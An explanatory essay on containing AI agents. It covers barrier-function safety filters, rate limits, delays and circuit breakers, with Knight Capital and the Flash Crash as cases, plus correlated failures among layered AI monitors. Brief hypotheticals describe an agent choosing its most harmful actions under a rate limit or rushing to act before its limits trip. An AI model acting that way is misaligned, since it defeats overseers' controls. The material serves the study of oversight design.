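For the car, let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the acceleration, with braking as a negative number. A suitable h is the distance left over after an emergency stop, d − v²/16. The distance to the wall shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance grows at rate v·a/8, so dh/dt = −v(1 + a/8). The filter's condition then becomes a ≤ 8(αh/v − 1). With α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, it gives these limits:

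| Distance to wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 105 m | 80 m | 8 m/s² |
| 65 m | 40 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
| 45 m | 20 m | −4 m/s² (half braking) |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter passes a request within the limit unchanged and otherwise substitutes the closest action that satisfies the condition. A larger α lets the driver go further before the filter intervenes and makes the intervention more abrupt.

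The Robotarium, a laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe, lets anyone submit a program over the internet to drive small wheeled robots around a 12-by-14-foot arena. The operators could not realistically verify every program in advance, so a safety filter based on barrier functions prevents the robots from colliding.

### What the guarantee needs

The proof depends on five conditions. Someone must define the safe set, and the filter must have a sound model of what each action does and be able to measure the state. The actuator must be strong enough to keep the system in the safe set, and every action must pass through the filter.

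An error in the model can void the guarantee. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², a filter designed for 8 m/s² will begin full braking 25 metres from the wall, and the car will hit it at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. The designer can assume the worst case instead, but then the filter will begin full braking at 50 metres even on a dry road. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that stays safe under every disturbance within a stated range, but its guarantee still depends on someone stating that range correctly.

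The filter also has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the backup controller and the decision module work in every control cycle, so an operating system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. *S3A* (2012) describes a design that moves both onto a separate chip from the processor that runs the untrusted controller.

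The table below applies the five conditions to a warehouse robot, an agent that maintains a company's customer database, and a drug-discovery agent with access to the web, a computer and a laboratory's ordering system.

| Condition | Warehouse robot | Database agent | Open-ended research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined safe set | Minimum distance from people and shelves | Every record is recoverable, and no record leaves the company | No list covers the harmful things it might discover or cause |
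| Sound model of effects | Laws of motion, with a margin for error | Good inside the database, poor for people and programs that use the data | Poor, since nobody has seen the results before |
| Measurable state | Position and speed | Contents of the database | Files and orders, but not what others do with its findings |
| Enough actuator power | Brakes | Undoing changes, restoring copies | Stopping further work, but not recalling what is already public |
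| No route around the filter | One connection to the motors | Feasible if the agent has a single restricted account | Hard, because each tool is another route |

The robot meets all five conditions fairly well. The database agent comes closer to meeting them than one might expect, because databases have a counterpart to the car's stopping distance. Most let a program make a group of changes provisionally, check the result and undo everything if it breaks a rule. A filter can also check whether the company could still restore every record after each command. Deleting a table passes this test if an intact copy exists beyond the agent's reach. But data that has left the company can't be made secret again, so the filter has to stop such transfers before they happen. The filter will also miss a wrong address if its format is valid.

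Nobody has written down a plausible h for the research agent. Smaller filters can still bound parts of its work, for example by capping its budget or checking laboratory orders against a list of permitted chemicals. These filters guarantee limits on spending or chemical orders, but they don't cover what a discovery makes possible.

Hobbs and colleagues write that a filter should add to confidence in a system's safety but does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. They also warn that a filter adds components that can fail and creates more openings for a cyberattack.

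### Filters for language models

When a language model drives a physical machine, engineers can keep the filter in its usual place, between the controller and the machine. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes barrier filters that override or adjust a model's commands at that point. If the filter meets the five conditions, the guarantee about the machine's motion is as strong as it would be for any other controller.

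A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its internal calculations produce a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. To filter what the model writes, researchers can treat the sequence of hidden states as a path and try to keep it inside a safe region.

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) does this in three stages. It first runs a model on questions and answers already labelled safe or unsafe and records the hidden states. It then trains a small neural network to give the safe states positive values and the unsafe ones negative values, and uses this network as the barrier function. Finally, while the model is writing, the filter calculates the smallest change to the next hidden state that satisfies the barrier condition, and the model continues from the altered state. The method can merge several barriers, such as one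 for violence and one for privacy, into one. It doesn't change the model's parameters.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on four families of models against ten kinds of attack. They report that far fewer attacks succeeded, that the models kept their performance on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, and that steering was 58 to 79 times faster than with the closest existing method. These results are useful, but the guarantee is much weaker than the car's, because this barrier is a classifier fitted to examples, whereas the car's h follows from the laws of motion. The labels apply to whole answers, so even a harmless opening sentence counts as unsafe if the answer later turns harmful. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only if the learned barrier captures the intended safety property. If the classifier mistakes a harmful state for a safe one, the filter will let it through.

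Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, address a narrower weakness of ordinary barrier filters, which let the path come arbitrarily close to the boundary between toxic and non-toxic text and so leave little room for error. Their filter keeps a set distance from the boundary. They prove that the path never violates this margin if it starts far enough inside and certain conditions hold, roughly that the filter can push the hidden state in the necessary direction and that the classifier's score responds. They illustrate the proof with simulations on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A toxicity classifier still defines the boundary, so the proof is about the classifier's score and applies to actual toxicity only as far as the classifier is accurate.

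Both methods deal with text, but the harm an agent does depends on the effects of that text. A command to delete a table contains no toxic language, but it may be harmful depending on which table it deletes and whether a copy exists. A filter can determine this only from the database.

### Two proposals for a more general theory

Two papers from 2025 argue that AI safety needs formal control theory more broadly. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025), a position paper, objects that much safety research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or combine. It proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from physical hardware through training and model behaviour to interactions among AI systems and public policy. For each layer, researchers would specify what they can measure, what they can adjust and how this affects the neighbouring layers.

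Perrier gives a toy example with two layers. Training adjusts a model's parameters with some random noise, and a single safety score depends linearly on those parameters, with further noise added. Established theory provides the best way to estimate the parameters of such a system from the score and to correct them. Perrier presents the linear version only as the simplest stand-in, since a real model's behaviour does not depend linearly on its parameters.

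Perrier argues that this approach can still work for AI models with billions of parameters, because control theory has tools for handling uncertainty and even approximate models of a system can yield safety bounds. This is true when someone can bound the approximation's error, as with a car's brakes on a wet road. No such bound exists yet for an AI agent's behaviour in general, and Perrier lists tractable and faithful models of agents among the tasks for future research.

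Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, are more cautious about how much of control theory carries over to AI. Control theory was developed for systems with explicit equations, while a neural network's behaviour is implicit in what it has learned from data. They accept that safety filters already protect some AI systems but argue that the method does not extend to AI in general. They add that handing control to a conventional system at set thresholds works more widely but limits what the AI can do. They propose a new field, "data control", which would first define stability, robustness and sensitivity for AI systems in general and then adapt the definitions to each class of system. This is a research programme and offers no guarantee for any present-day agent.

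### Does the halting problem rule out containment?

Some writers believe no theory could close this gap. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) bases its argument on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run forever.

No program can always tell whether another program would harm people. If such a checker existed, it could be run on any harmless program T with a harmful step added to run after T finishes. The combined program would do harm exactly when T finishes, so the checker could tell whether T finishes. Turing proved that no program can do this for every T. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and conclude that nobody can compute how to contain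 it.

The proof is valid, but the conclusion depends on their definition of containment. They call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A filter that rejects everything it cannot verify doesn't have to meet that standard, so it can block the combined program above without working out whether T finishes. The theorem shows that any filter that always reaches a verdict must misjudge some programs, but the designer can ensure that every mistake is an unnecessary rejection.

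A filter can also examine actions instead of programs. The car's filter does this without a theory of the driver, and a filter on the combined program could let T run for any length of time and then block the harmful step. This works if the filter can recognise that step as harmful when it comes, but not if the step looks ordinary and causes harm through a long chain of consequences, because the filter would again have to predict what will happen in the world.

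Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers can verify highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that people run billions of unverified programs every day without catastrophe. But they argue that verifying only restricted programs is of no use for a superintelligence, because people would want one to work on problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which no restricted program can handle. The dispute is therefore about how much useful work a system can still do when a filter rejects everything it cannot verify.

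Suppose the database agent proposes 1,000 changes a day and its filter can verify 900 of them. If a person needs five minutes to check each of the other 100, checking them takes more than eight hours a day, most of it spent approving harmless changes. If the filter can verify only 50 of a research agent's 1,000 proposed steps, checking the rest takes about 79 hours a day. The steps the filter cannot verify probably include the most valuable ones, since those are the least like anything people have tried before.

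Unnecessary rejections also tempt people to weaken the filter. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up", a sudden climb with no ground in the way, would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and gave pilots an off switch. Hobbs and colleagues say that this order of priorities proved critical to the system's acceptance. A company that runs an AI agent under a very cautious filter may also be tempted to weaken it, and the danger the filter guards against may be less obvious than a ground collision.

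In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider adds four limits to the one from the halting problem. Orders can contradict themselves, as "Disobey this order" does. There is no agreed moral code to program in. A system that acts only on proof cannot prove that a more powerful successor is reliable. And an AI that pursues a goal may treat safety rules as obstacles. From these she concludes that complete control is impossible, defining it as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. However, a filter can enforce a safety requirement even when the system's actions can't be fully predicted. The Robotarium's operators cannot predict what a stranger's program will do, but their filter still prevents collisions.

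Haider's practical conclusion is close to the engineers'. She recommends giving up on perfect containment and using monitoring, human oversight and partial verification to keep the error rate low. How low it must be depends on how much harm an error would do. If a filter wrongly approves one action in 10,000, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day will get a bad one through about once every ten days. A company can tolerate that rate if the bad actions only damage a database it has backed up, but not if one could release a dangerous organism.

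## When does friction limit harm, and when does it only add cost?

A company can slow the agent down to make such errors rarer, even without improving the filter. If it allows 100 actions a day instead of 1,000, a bad one gets through about every 100 days instead of every ten. But the agent also does only a tenth as much useful work. Friction is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the useful work lost. That depends on what it slows down and on whether anyone uses the extra time.

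### Five kinds of friction

Rate limits and budgets cap how many actions an agent can take or how much it can spend. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. Limits on how often the agents can act and how many devices they can change at once prevent an agent stuck in a loop from breaking the whole network in a minute.

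A mandatory delay makes an agent's action wait a fixed time before it takes effect, so that a person or another program can cancel it. If nobody checks during a 24-hour delay, a fraudulent payment does the same damage a day later. Human approval is a delay that lasts until somebody says yes, and its effectiveness depends on that person's attention. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, discuss designs that make people wait a few seconds before they see an AI system's advice. They warn that too much friction frustrates people and that people can get used to it. They also expect that a technique that helps one person working with one AI system may be useless or harmful in a large organisation.

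Limited and expiring permissions restrict what an agent can access and for how long. In Malik's network, an agent may have access to only one data centre or one type of device. A permission that lapses after an hour also limits the damage a forgotten agent can do.

Charging a fee for each action reduces harm if the agent, or whoever pays its bills, responds by dropping harmful actions. But fees deter the least profitable actions first, and those may not be the harmful ones. A charge of $1 per e-mail would stop a charity's newsletter but not a fraud that earns $500 per e-mail.

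A circuit breaker automatically slows or halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. If Malik's agents fail too often at repairing one type of fault, they lose some of their autonomy for that type. If failures rise across all types, the whole system can go back to only advising human engineers. A circuit breaker adds little delay when things are normal, but it needs a sensor that detects the problem.

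Malik reports that the agents resolved over 90% of well-understood faults by themselves and cut repair times from hours to minutes, and that their unnecessary repairs had no effect that customers could see. So friction need not cancel the benefits of automation. However, this is an insider's account by a Microsoft engineer, and it gives no incident counts and no comparison with a version without the limits.

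### A basic estimate of harm

The harm an agent does before someone stops it is roughly:

harm = action rate × time to stop × chance of harm × size of harm

Suppose a purchasing agent places 120 orders an hour, 2% of them are for the wrong goods, and each mistake costs $150 to put right. If the company notices after three hours, the estimate is 120 × 3 × 0.02 × $150 = $1,080. Each kind of friction lowers at least one of the four terms:

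| Friction | Example | Term it lowers | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $1,080 |
| Rate limit | At most 40 orders an hour | Action rate | $360 |
| Mandatory delay | Orders wait two hours, and the company cancels those still waiting | Time to stop | $360 |
| Limited permission | No large orders, so the average mistake costs $60 | Size of harm | $432 |
| Fee | The agent double-checks doubtful orders, and errors fall to 1% | Chance of harm | $540 |
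| Circuit breaker | Automatic stop after half an hour | Time to stop | $180 |

The savings multiply, so the estimate falls to $60 with both the rate limit and the circuit breaker. The two also differ in when they disrupt the agent's work. The rate limit constantly delays two-thirds of its orders, while the circuit breaker has no effect until it trips.

The estimate assumes that harm accumulates at a steady pace, so it is much too low for a harm that doubles every few minutes. It also treats the chance of harm as fixed, but an agent that wanted to do damage and was limited to ten actions a day would choose the ten most harmful.

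Friction does not limit harm when one action can do irreversible damage. Suppose each of an agent's actions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting the only copy of a company's customer records. The first deletion does all the damage, so stopping the agent afterward doesn't help, however quickly it happens. A rate limit only postpones the loss. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one deletion is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, whether the agent takes them in a day or over a year.

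Only friction that acts before the deletion helps here, such as permissions that don't allow deleting records, or a delay while someone checks. If there is a backup the agent can't reach, restoring the deleted files takes only a few hours, and the estimate applies again. Malik's design requires every action to be reversible. It saves a device's settings before an agent changes them, and refers to a human any action that could affect too much of the network.

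### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Financial markets are a natural experiment in friction. Exchanges apply their limits to every order, whether it comes from a pension fund, a speculator or a faulty program, and they record trades to the second.

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million on unwanted trades it made in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was updating the software that sends its customers' orders to the exchanges, and a technician did not copy the new code to one of eight servers. The old code on that server no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. As a result, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

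That is about 89,000 trades a minute at an average loss of $115 each, or roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, a stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. These figures count only Knight's own losses. Its trades also helped move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, which hurt some other traders and benefited others.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained positions. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, so if they grew evenly, they passed the limit within a second. An automatic stop at that moment would have kept the loss to roughly $140,000. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders automatically.

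Knight's monitoring was also poor. Its main tool did not display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so this one kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began to make the same mistake. An internal system had also sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before trading began at 9:30, the first at about 8:01, but nobody acted on them.

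A safety filter that checks orders one at a time might not have helped, because the problem was the number of trades, and many would have looked ordinary. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it. A rule in force since 2011 required brokers to automatically block orders that exceeded pre-set capital limits. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its systems traded on test data, but it fixed only that system.

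### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

An automatic trading stop may have worked on 6 May 2010, when it coincided with a recovery. At 2:32 p.m. that day, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the regulators' finding that the company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

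The 9% rule tied the program's selling rate to trading volume, which was a bad proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. *What caused the flash crash* (The Economist, 2010) explains that fast traders were buying contracts and reselling them to one another, which produced a lot of volume but few real buyers. Volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level, so the rule allowed the program to sell nearly eight times as fast, just when the market was least able to absorb the sales.

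The price fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange's circuit breaker paused trading for five seconds. According to FIA, a futures industry trade association, this mechanism is meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order sells automatically once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, the exchange accepts new orders and matches them with the waiting stop-loss orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied, then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

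A five-second pause is long enough for other programs to send in buy orders, but too short for people to work out what is happening. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the trade publication FOW, reports that the selling program went on selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising. If the pause did cause the recovery, it worked while the largest seller was still following the same instructions, as supporters of containment would hope.

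A single event can't establish that, because the selling might have been about to end anyway. FIA also reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders than before were waiting near the current price. In FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an advisory committee say that the pause worked well that day but might be too short after a big news event. Drum (2010) concluded more gloomily in *Mother Jones* that a market is not very stable to begin with if one $4 billion sale can wipe it out.

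In individual shares, pauses made matters worse. Market makers, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers while other people's sell orders kept arriving. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The market-wide halt never took effect because the Dow Jones index fell 9.2%, short of the 10% threshold (IEX, 2020).

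The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers at once, whereas the market makers' pauses stopped only their own trading. A company that builds a circuit breaker for its AI agents faces a similar problem if other systems depend on those agents. Halting an agent that restocks a hospital's medicines prevents correct orders as well as wrong ones.

### Does the prospect of a halt make people rush?

Regulators later tightened the market-wide rule, so a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops share trading across the United States for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

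Critics of such halts point to the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it locks them in, making the market fall faster as it nears the threshold. Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, according to MIT Sloan. Halts are too rare to study by themselves, so the researchers tested whether trading changed as the market got closer to the nearest threshold. Chen concludes that fear of an imminent halt makes some investors sell aggressively and makes the market more volatile.

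The World Federation of Exchanges found the opposite when it examined the March 2020 halts. In its data, traders tended to hold back just before a halt, and afterwards returns steadied and selling pressure eased. The federation represents the exchanges that run these halts, so it is not neutral, but it used detailed trade and quote records. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold. This fits the magnet effect, although prices may also fall faster during a panic without any threshold nearby. The center also cites the New York Stock Exchange's report that on three of the four days, the market stayed near the 7% mark for most of the remaining session. On the fourth, 16 March, the loss later grew to almost twice that.

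*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, which suggests that some used the 15-minute halt to look for bargains.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% move in a leading share index and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% move. Within four trading days, both halts had been triggered twice and the market had lost more than 10%. The authorities then suspended the scheme. After the first halt, the index could fall only two more percentage points before trading stopped for the day, which gave anyone who still wanted to sell a good reason to hurry.

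On this evidence, a trading halt can probably steady a falling market, but a badly placed threshold can speed up the fall. The magnet effect depends on traders who know where the threshold is and stand to lose if they haven't traded before it trips. An AI agent that can read its own limits might have a similar reason to act before they take effect.

### Should every order wait?

Trading halts apply only in emergencies, but some market designs slow trading all the time. A speed bump holds every incoming order for a fixed fraction of a second. The delay reduces the fastest traders' advantage but is far too short for anyone to find a mistake. A batch auction collects orders over a short interval and executes them together at one price, so arriving a millisecond earlier brings no advantage.

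Kirilenko and colleagues recommend that exchanges pause trading briefly when orders become badly unbalanced, then reopen with an auction. They prefer this to taxes, limits or fees on fast traders, because they think those traders would pass the cost on, mostly to the investors with the least technology. They based the recommendation on how traders behaved in the Flash Crash and did not test it. They also could not directly estimate how much fast trading costs market makers, because they lost access to the data.

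A regulator could go further and require a delay between an AI agent's decision to trade and the trade itself. If each of Knight's orders had waited one minute, about 89,000 would have been queued at any moment. A program that compared them with the customers' 212 orders could have cancelled them all before the first one reached the market. Without that comparison, Knight would have suffered much the same loss a minute later.

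The delay would also apply to agents that were behaving well. An agent trying to protect a pension fund from falling prices would have to accept whatever price was available a minute later. The recovery from the Flash Crash also relied on buyers who could respond within seconds. If every buyer had been forced to wait a minute, the five-second pause might have ended with hardly any new buy orders. A delay that begins only when something looks wrong avoids most of these problems, but like any circuit breaker, it depends on a good sensor.

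### Friction in a simulated agent economy

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested several kinds of friction on simulated agents. In their framework, SWARM, agents propose transactions to each other. A formula uses signals such as task progress and rejected work to estimate the probability p that each transaction is beneficial. Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over the transactions the agents accept, so a toxicity of 0.300 means an average 30% chance of harm. Welfare reflects what the agents gain. Most agents follow fixed scripts for types such as honest, opportunistic, deceptive and adversarial.

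Aiersilan and Savitt ran seven scenarios with five random seeds each. The strict-governance scenario combined a 10% transaction tax, random audits, reputations that fade over time, and a circuit breaker that freezes an agent whose recent toxicity exceeds 0.35. Welfare was 108.5, 40% lower than the 181.4 in a baseline without these rules, and toxicity was 0.300 in both. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that strict governance can greatly reduce welfare without improving safety.

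The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Toxicity is an average per accepted transaction, so it can stay the same even when there are fewer transactions. At an average toxicity of 0.300, about 300 of 1,000 transactions would be harmful, compared with about 180 of 600. Strict governance considerably reduced the number of transactions, so it may have prevented a good deal of harm. In another scenario, with many adversarial agents, the safeguards eventually shut down all activity, yet toxicity was still 0.308.

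The two scenarios also had different populations. The baseline had three honest agents, one opportunistic and one deceptive. The strict scenario added another opportunistic agent and an adversarial one, and it attached larger gains and losses to each transaction. Toxicity was equal even though the strict scenario had a worse set of agents, so the rules may have helped.

The tests that changed one setting at a time are better evidence. They appear to start from the strict scenario, since the rows for a 10% tax and a threshold of 0.35 exactly match that scenario's results.

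| Setting changed | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax 0% | 0.294 | 136.2 |
| Transaction tax 10% | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| Transaction tax 30% | 0.313 | 72.4 |
| Circuit breaker at 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.2 |
| Circuit breaker at 0.35 | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| Circuit breaker at 0.50 | 0.333 | 143.9 |
| Circuit breaker at 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 |

Raising the transaction tax from 0% to 30% cut welfare by nearly half, and toxicity rose slightly. The tax applies equally to good and bad transactions, so there is no reason to expect it to deter the bad ones more.

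The circuit breaker did better. Tightening the threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 reduced toxicity by about 8% and welfare by 26%. Tightening it further to 0.20 worsened both, probably because that threshold freezes typical honest agents. With the standard settings, their transactions had an average p of 0.742, which is a toxicity of 0.258. A threshold of 0.35 spares them and still catches the adversarial agents, whose average toxicity was about 0.90. The value of 0.35 is specific to this population, but the method of measuring normal behaviour first and then setting the threshold somewhat above it is more general.

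Aiersilan and Savitt also made agents pay for the expected harm of their transactions. Toxicity stayed at 0.3150 whatever share of the harm they paid for, while welfare fell linearly from 262 to −68, as one would expect if the agents behaved exactly as before and only their payments changed. Part of the welfare loss may also come from how welfare is counted, since harm to others reduces an agent's payoff only when the agent has to pay for it. When a companion experiment combined full payment with an adaptive standard for accepting transactions, toxicity fell by 34% and welfare recovered. Charging for harm may therefore work much better on agents that can respond to the price.

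Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that their scripted agents treat taxes and freezes as accounting penalties and do not change their behaviour in response. They also acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the formula for p against human judgments of harm. So the simulation is more useful for comparing kinds of friction than for predicting how much a real set of rules would reduce welfare.

### When competitors do without it

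Even friction that clearly prevents more harm than it causes may not last if the company that adopts it bears the losses and others share the benefit. Kirilenko and colleagues describe how fast traders take the last contracts available at a good price just before the price moves, at the expense of slower traders. A firm that made its own trading agent wait a minute would get worse prices on many of its orders, while its competitors would get most of the benefit from the lower risk of a crash.

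Outside finance, the work itself can create pressure to act without waiting for approval. Malik argues that network failures can spread within seconds, while engineers take minutes to hours to investigate and repair them. If a rival's agents restore service in minutes, a company that requires approval for every repair will have longer outages and may lose customers. Its managers can see those outages but not the accidents that approval prevented.

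A market-wide halt stops every firm at once, so it largely prevents firms from being disadvantaged by pausing while their competitors keep trading. Even so, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found significant differences between exchanges in when trading resumed after the March 2020 halts.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, explains why most AI agents are harder to halt together. An organisation that runs all the agents in a system can slow any of them. If several organisations share a platform, they need common rules and someone to apply them. On the open internet, agents deal with strangers' agents under no common authority, so a company can rate-limit its own agents but not the ones they deal with. A stock exchange can pause trading for five seconds because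 every order on it passes through its computers, but no single system handles the actions of all AI agents.

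## Do more layers of oversight make failure less likely?

No single safeguard covers everything an AI agent does, so companies usually combine several. A monitor may check each action, a person may approve the risky ones, and an audit may look for anything they missed. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, and *The Singapore Consensus* organises its research agenda around it. An extra layer helps less if it tends to fail on the same occasions as the others.

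### The arithmetic of layers

If three safeguards each independently miss 10% of harmful actions, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. But if a single fault also defeats all three 2% of the time, together they miss about 2%, roughly 20 times as many. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. One example is a logging failure that leaves every layer without data.

| Number of layers | Missed if the layers are independent | Missed with a 2% common cause |
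|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

The fourth layer makes almost no difference. Halving the probability of the common cause would reduce the chance of failure with three layers to about 1.1%, which no number of extra layers could do.

Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that if ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. They compared seven techniques for aligning AI with seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. They left out monitoring, but at least one of the conditions applies to it too, since a developer who is unwilling to pay for safety may skimp on every layer.

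They also argue that a technique can be more useful than a more reliable one if it fails on different occasions from the others. Suppose a company's first monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. Adding a second monitor that misses only 5%, all of which the first also misses, leaves 5% undetected. Adding a less reliable monitor instead, one that misses 20% independently of the first, leaves only 2% undetected.

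### Why AI safeguards fail together

Two systems can fail together without ever communicating, because some cases are hard for both. Let b be the chance that an agent makes an error in a given case, and t the chance that a reviewer misses that error. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from earlier work on software reliability:

chance of an undetected error = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

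The covariance between the agent's and the reviewer's failure rates is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both. Suppose that each fails 55% of the time in the hardest tenth of cases and 5% of the time in the rest, and that their failures are otherwise independent. Each then fails 10% of the time on average. Multiplying these averages gives an undetected error in 1% of cases, but the actual rate is 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or about 3.3%.

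AI safeguards can share much more than hard cases. Ghanem's list includes training data, the underlying model, the vendor's training methods, the surrounding software, the method of checking, and the standard it applies. Buying a monitor from a different vendor removes only some of this overlap, since vendors often train on the same public data. Monitors from different vendors will also fail in the same outage if they run on the same cloud service. Ghanem worries most that one family of models will write software, defend it and test it, and fail in all three roles at once. Ghanem calls this an untested hypothesis, but there is closely related evidence.

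In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that 27 independently written versions of the same program tended to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents. They ran 48 programs on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification that all the agents had to follow.

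Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131, about two-thirds fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input on average.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same effect in AI judges, models that decide which of two answers is better. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much statistical information as this many independent judges:

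n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8.

Using better models did not make the judges' errors independent. Three leading models from different companies were 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Combined, they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading models alone reached 93.3%, so more independent evidence does not guarantee better decisions. These judges were choosing between answers, which is a different task from spotting a dangerous action,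 so the exact figures may not apply there.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. If the trend continues, AI overseers will make fewer mistakes individually but provide less of a check on one another.

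### Accidents without a broken part

Extra safeguards can also cause accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small faults will sooner or later combine into an unforeseen accident in any system that has both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly that people have little time or slack to step in. One of Perrow's cases was the Fermi reactor near Detroit. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that its designers had added late as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

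Safeguards on AI agents could interact in a similar way. Suppose a spending limit halts an agent halfway through updating a company's orders. A second safeguard detects the incomplete records and restores yesterday's copy, which erases today's orders even though both safeguards worked as designed. A mandatory delay before the restoration would loosen the coupling and give someone a chance to notice the problem.

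Perrow's critics point to organisations that run hazardous, tightly coupled operations with very few accidents. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found constant training, overlapping duties and a habit of reporting mistakes. In an emergency, whoever knew most made the decisions, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor on the flight deck could stop a landing.

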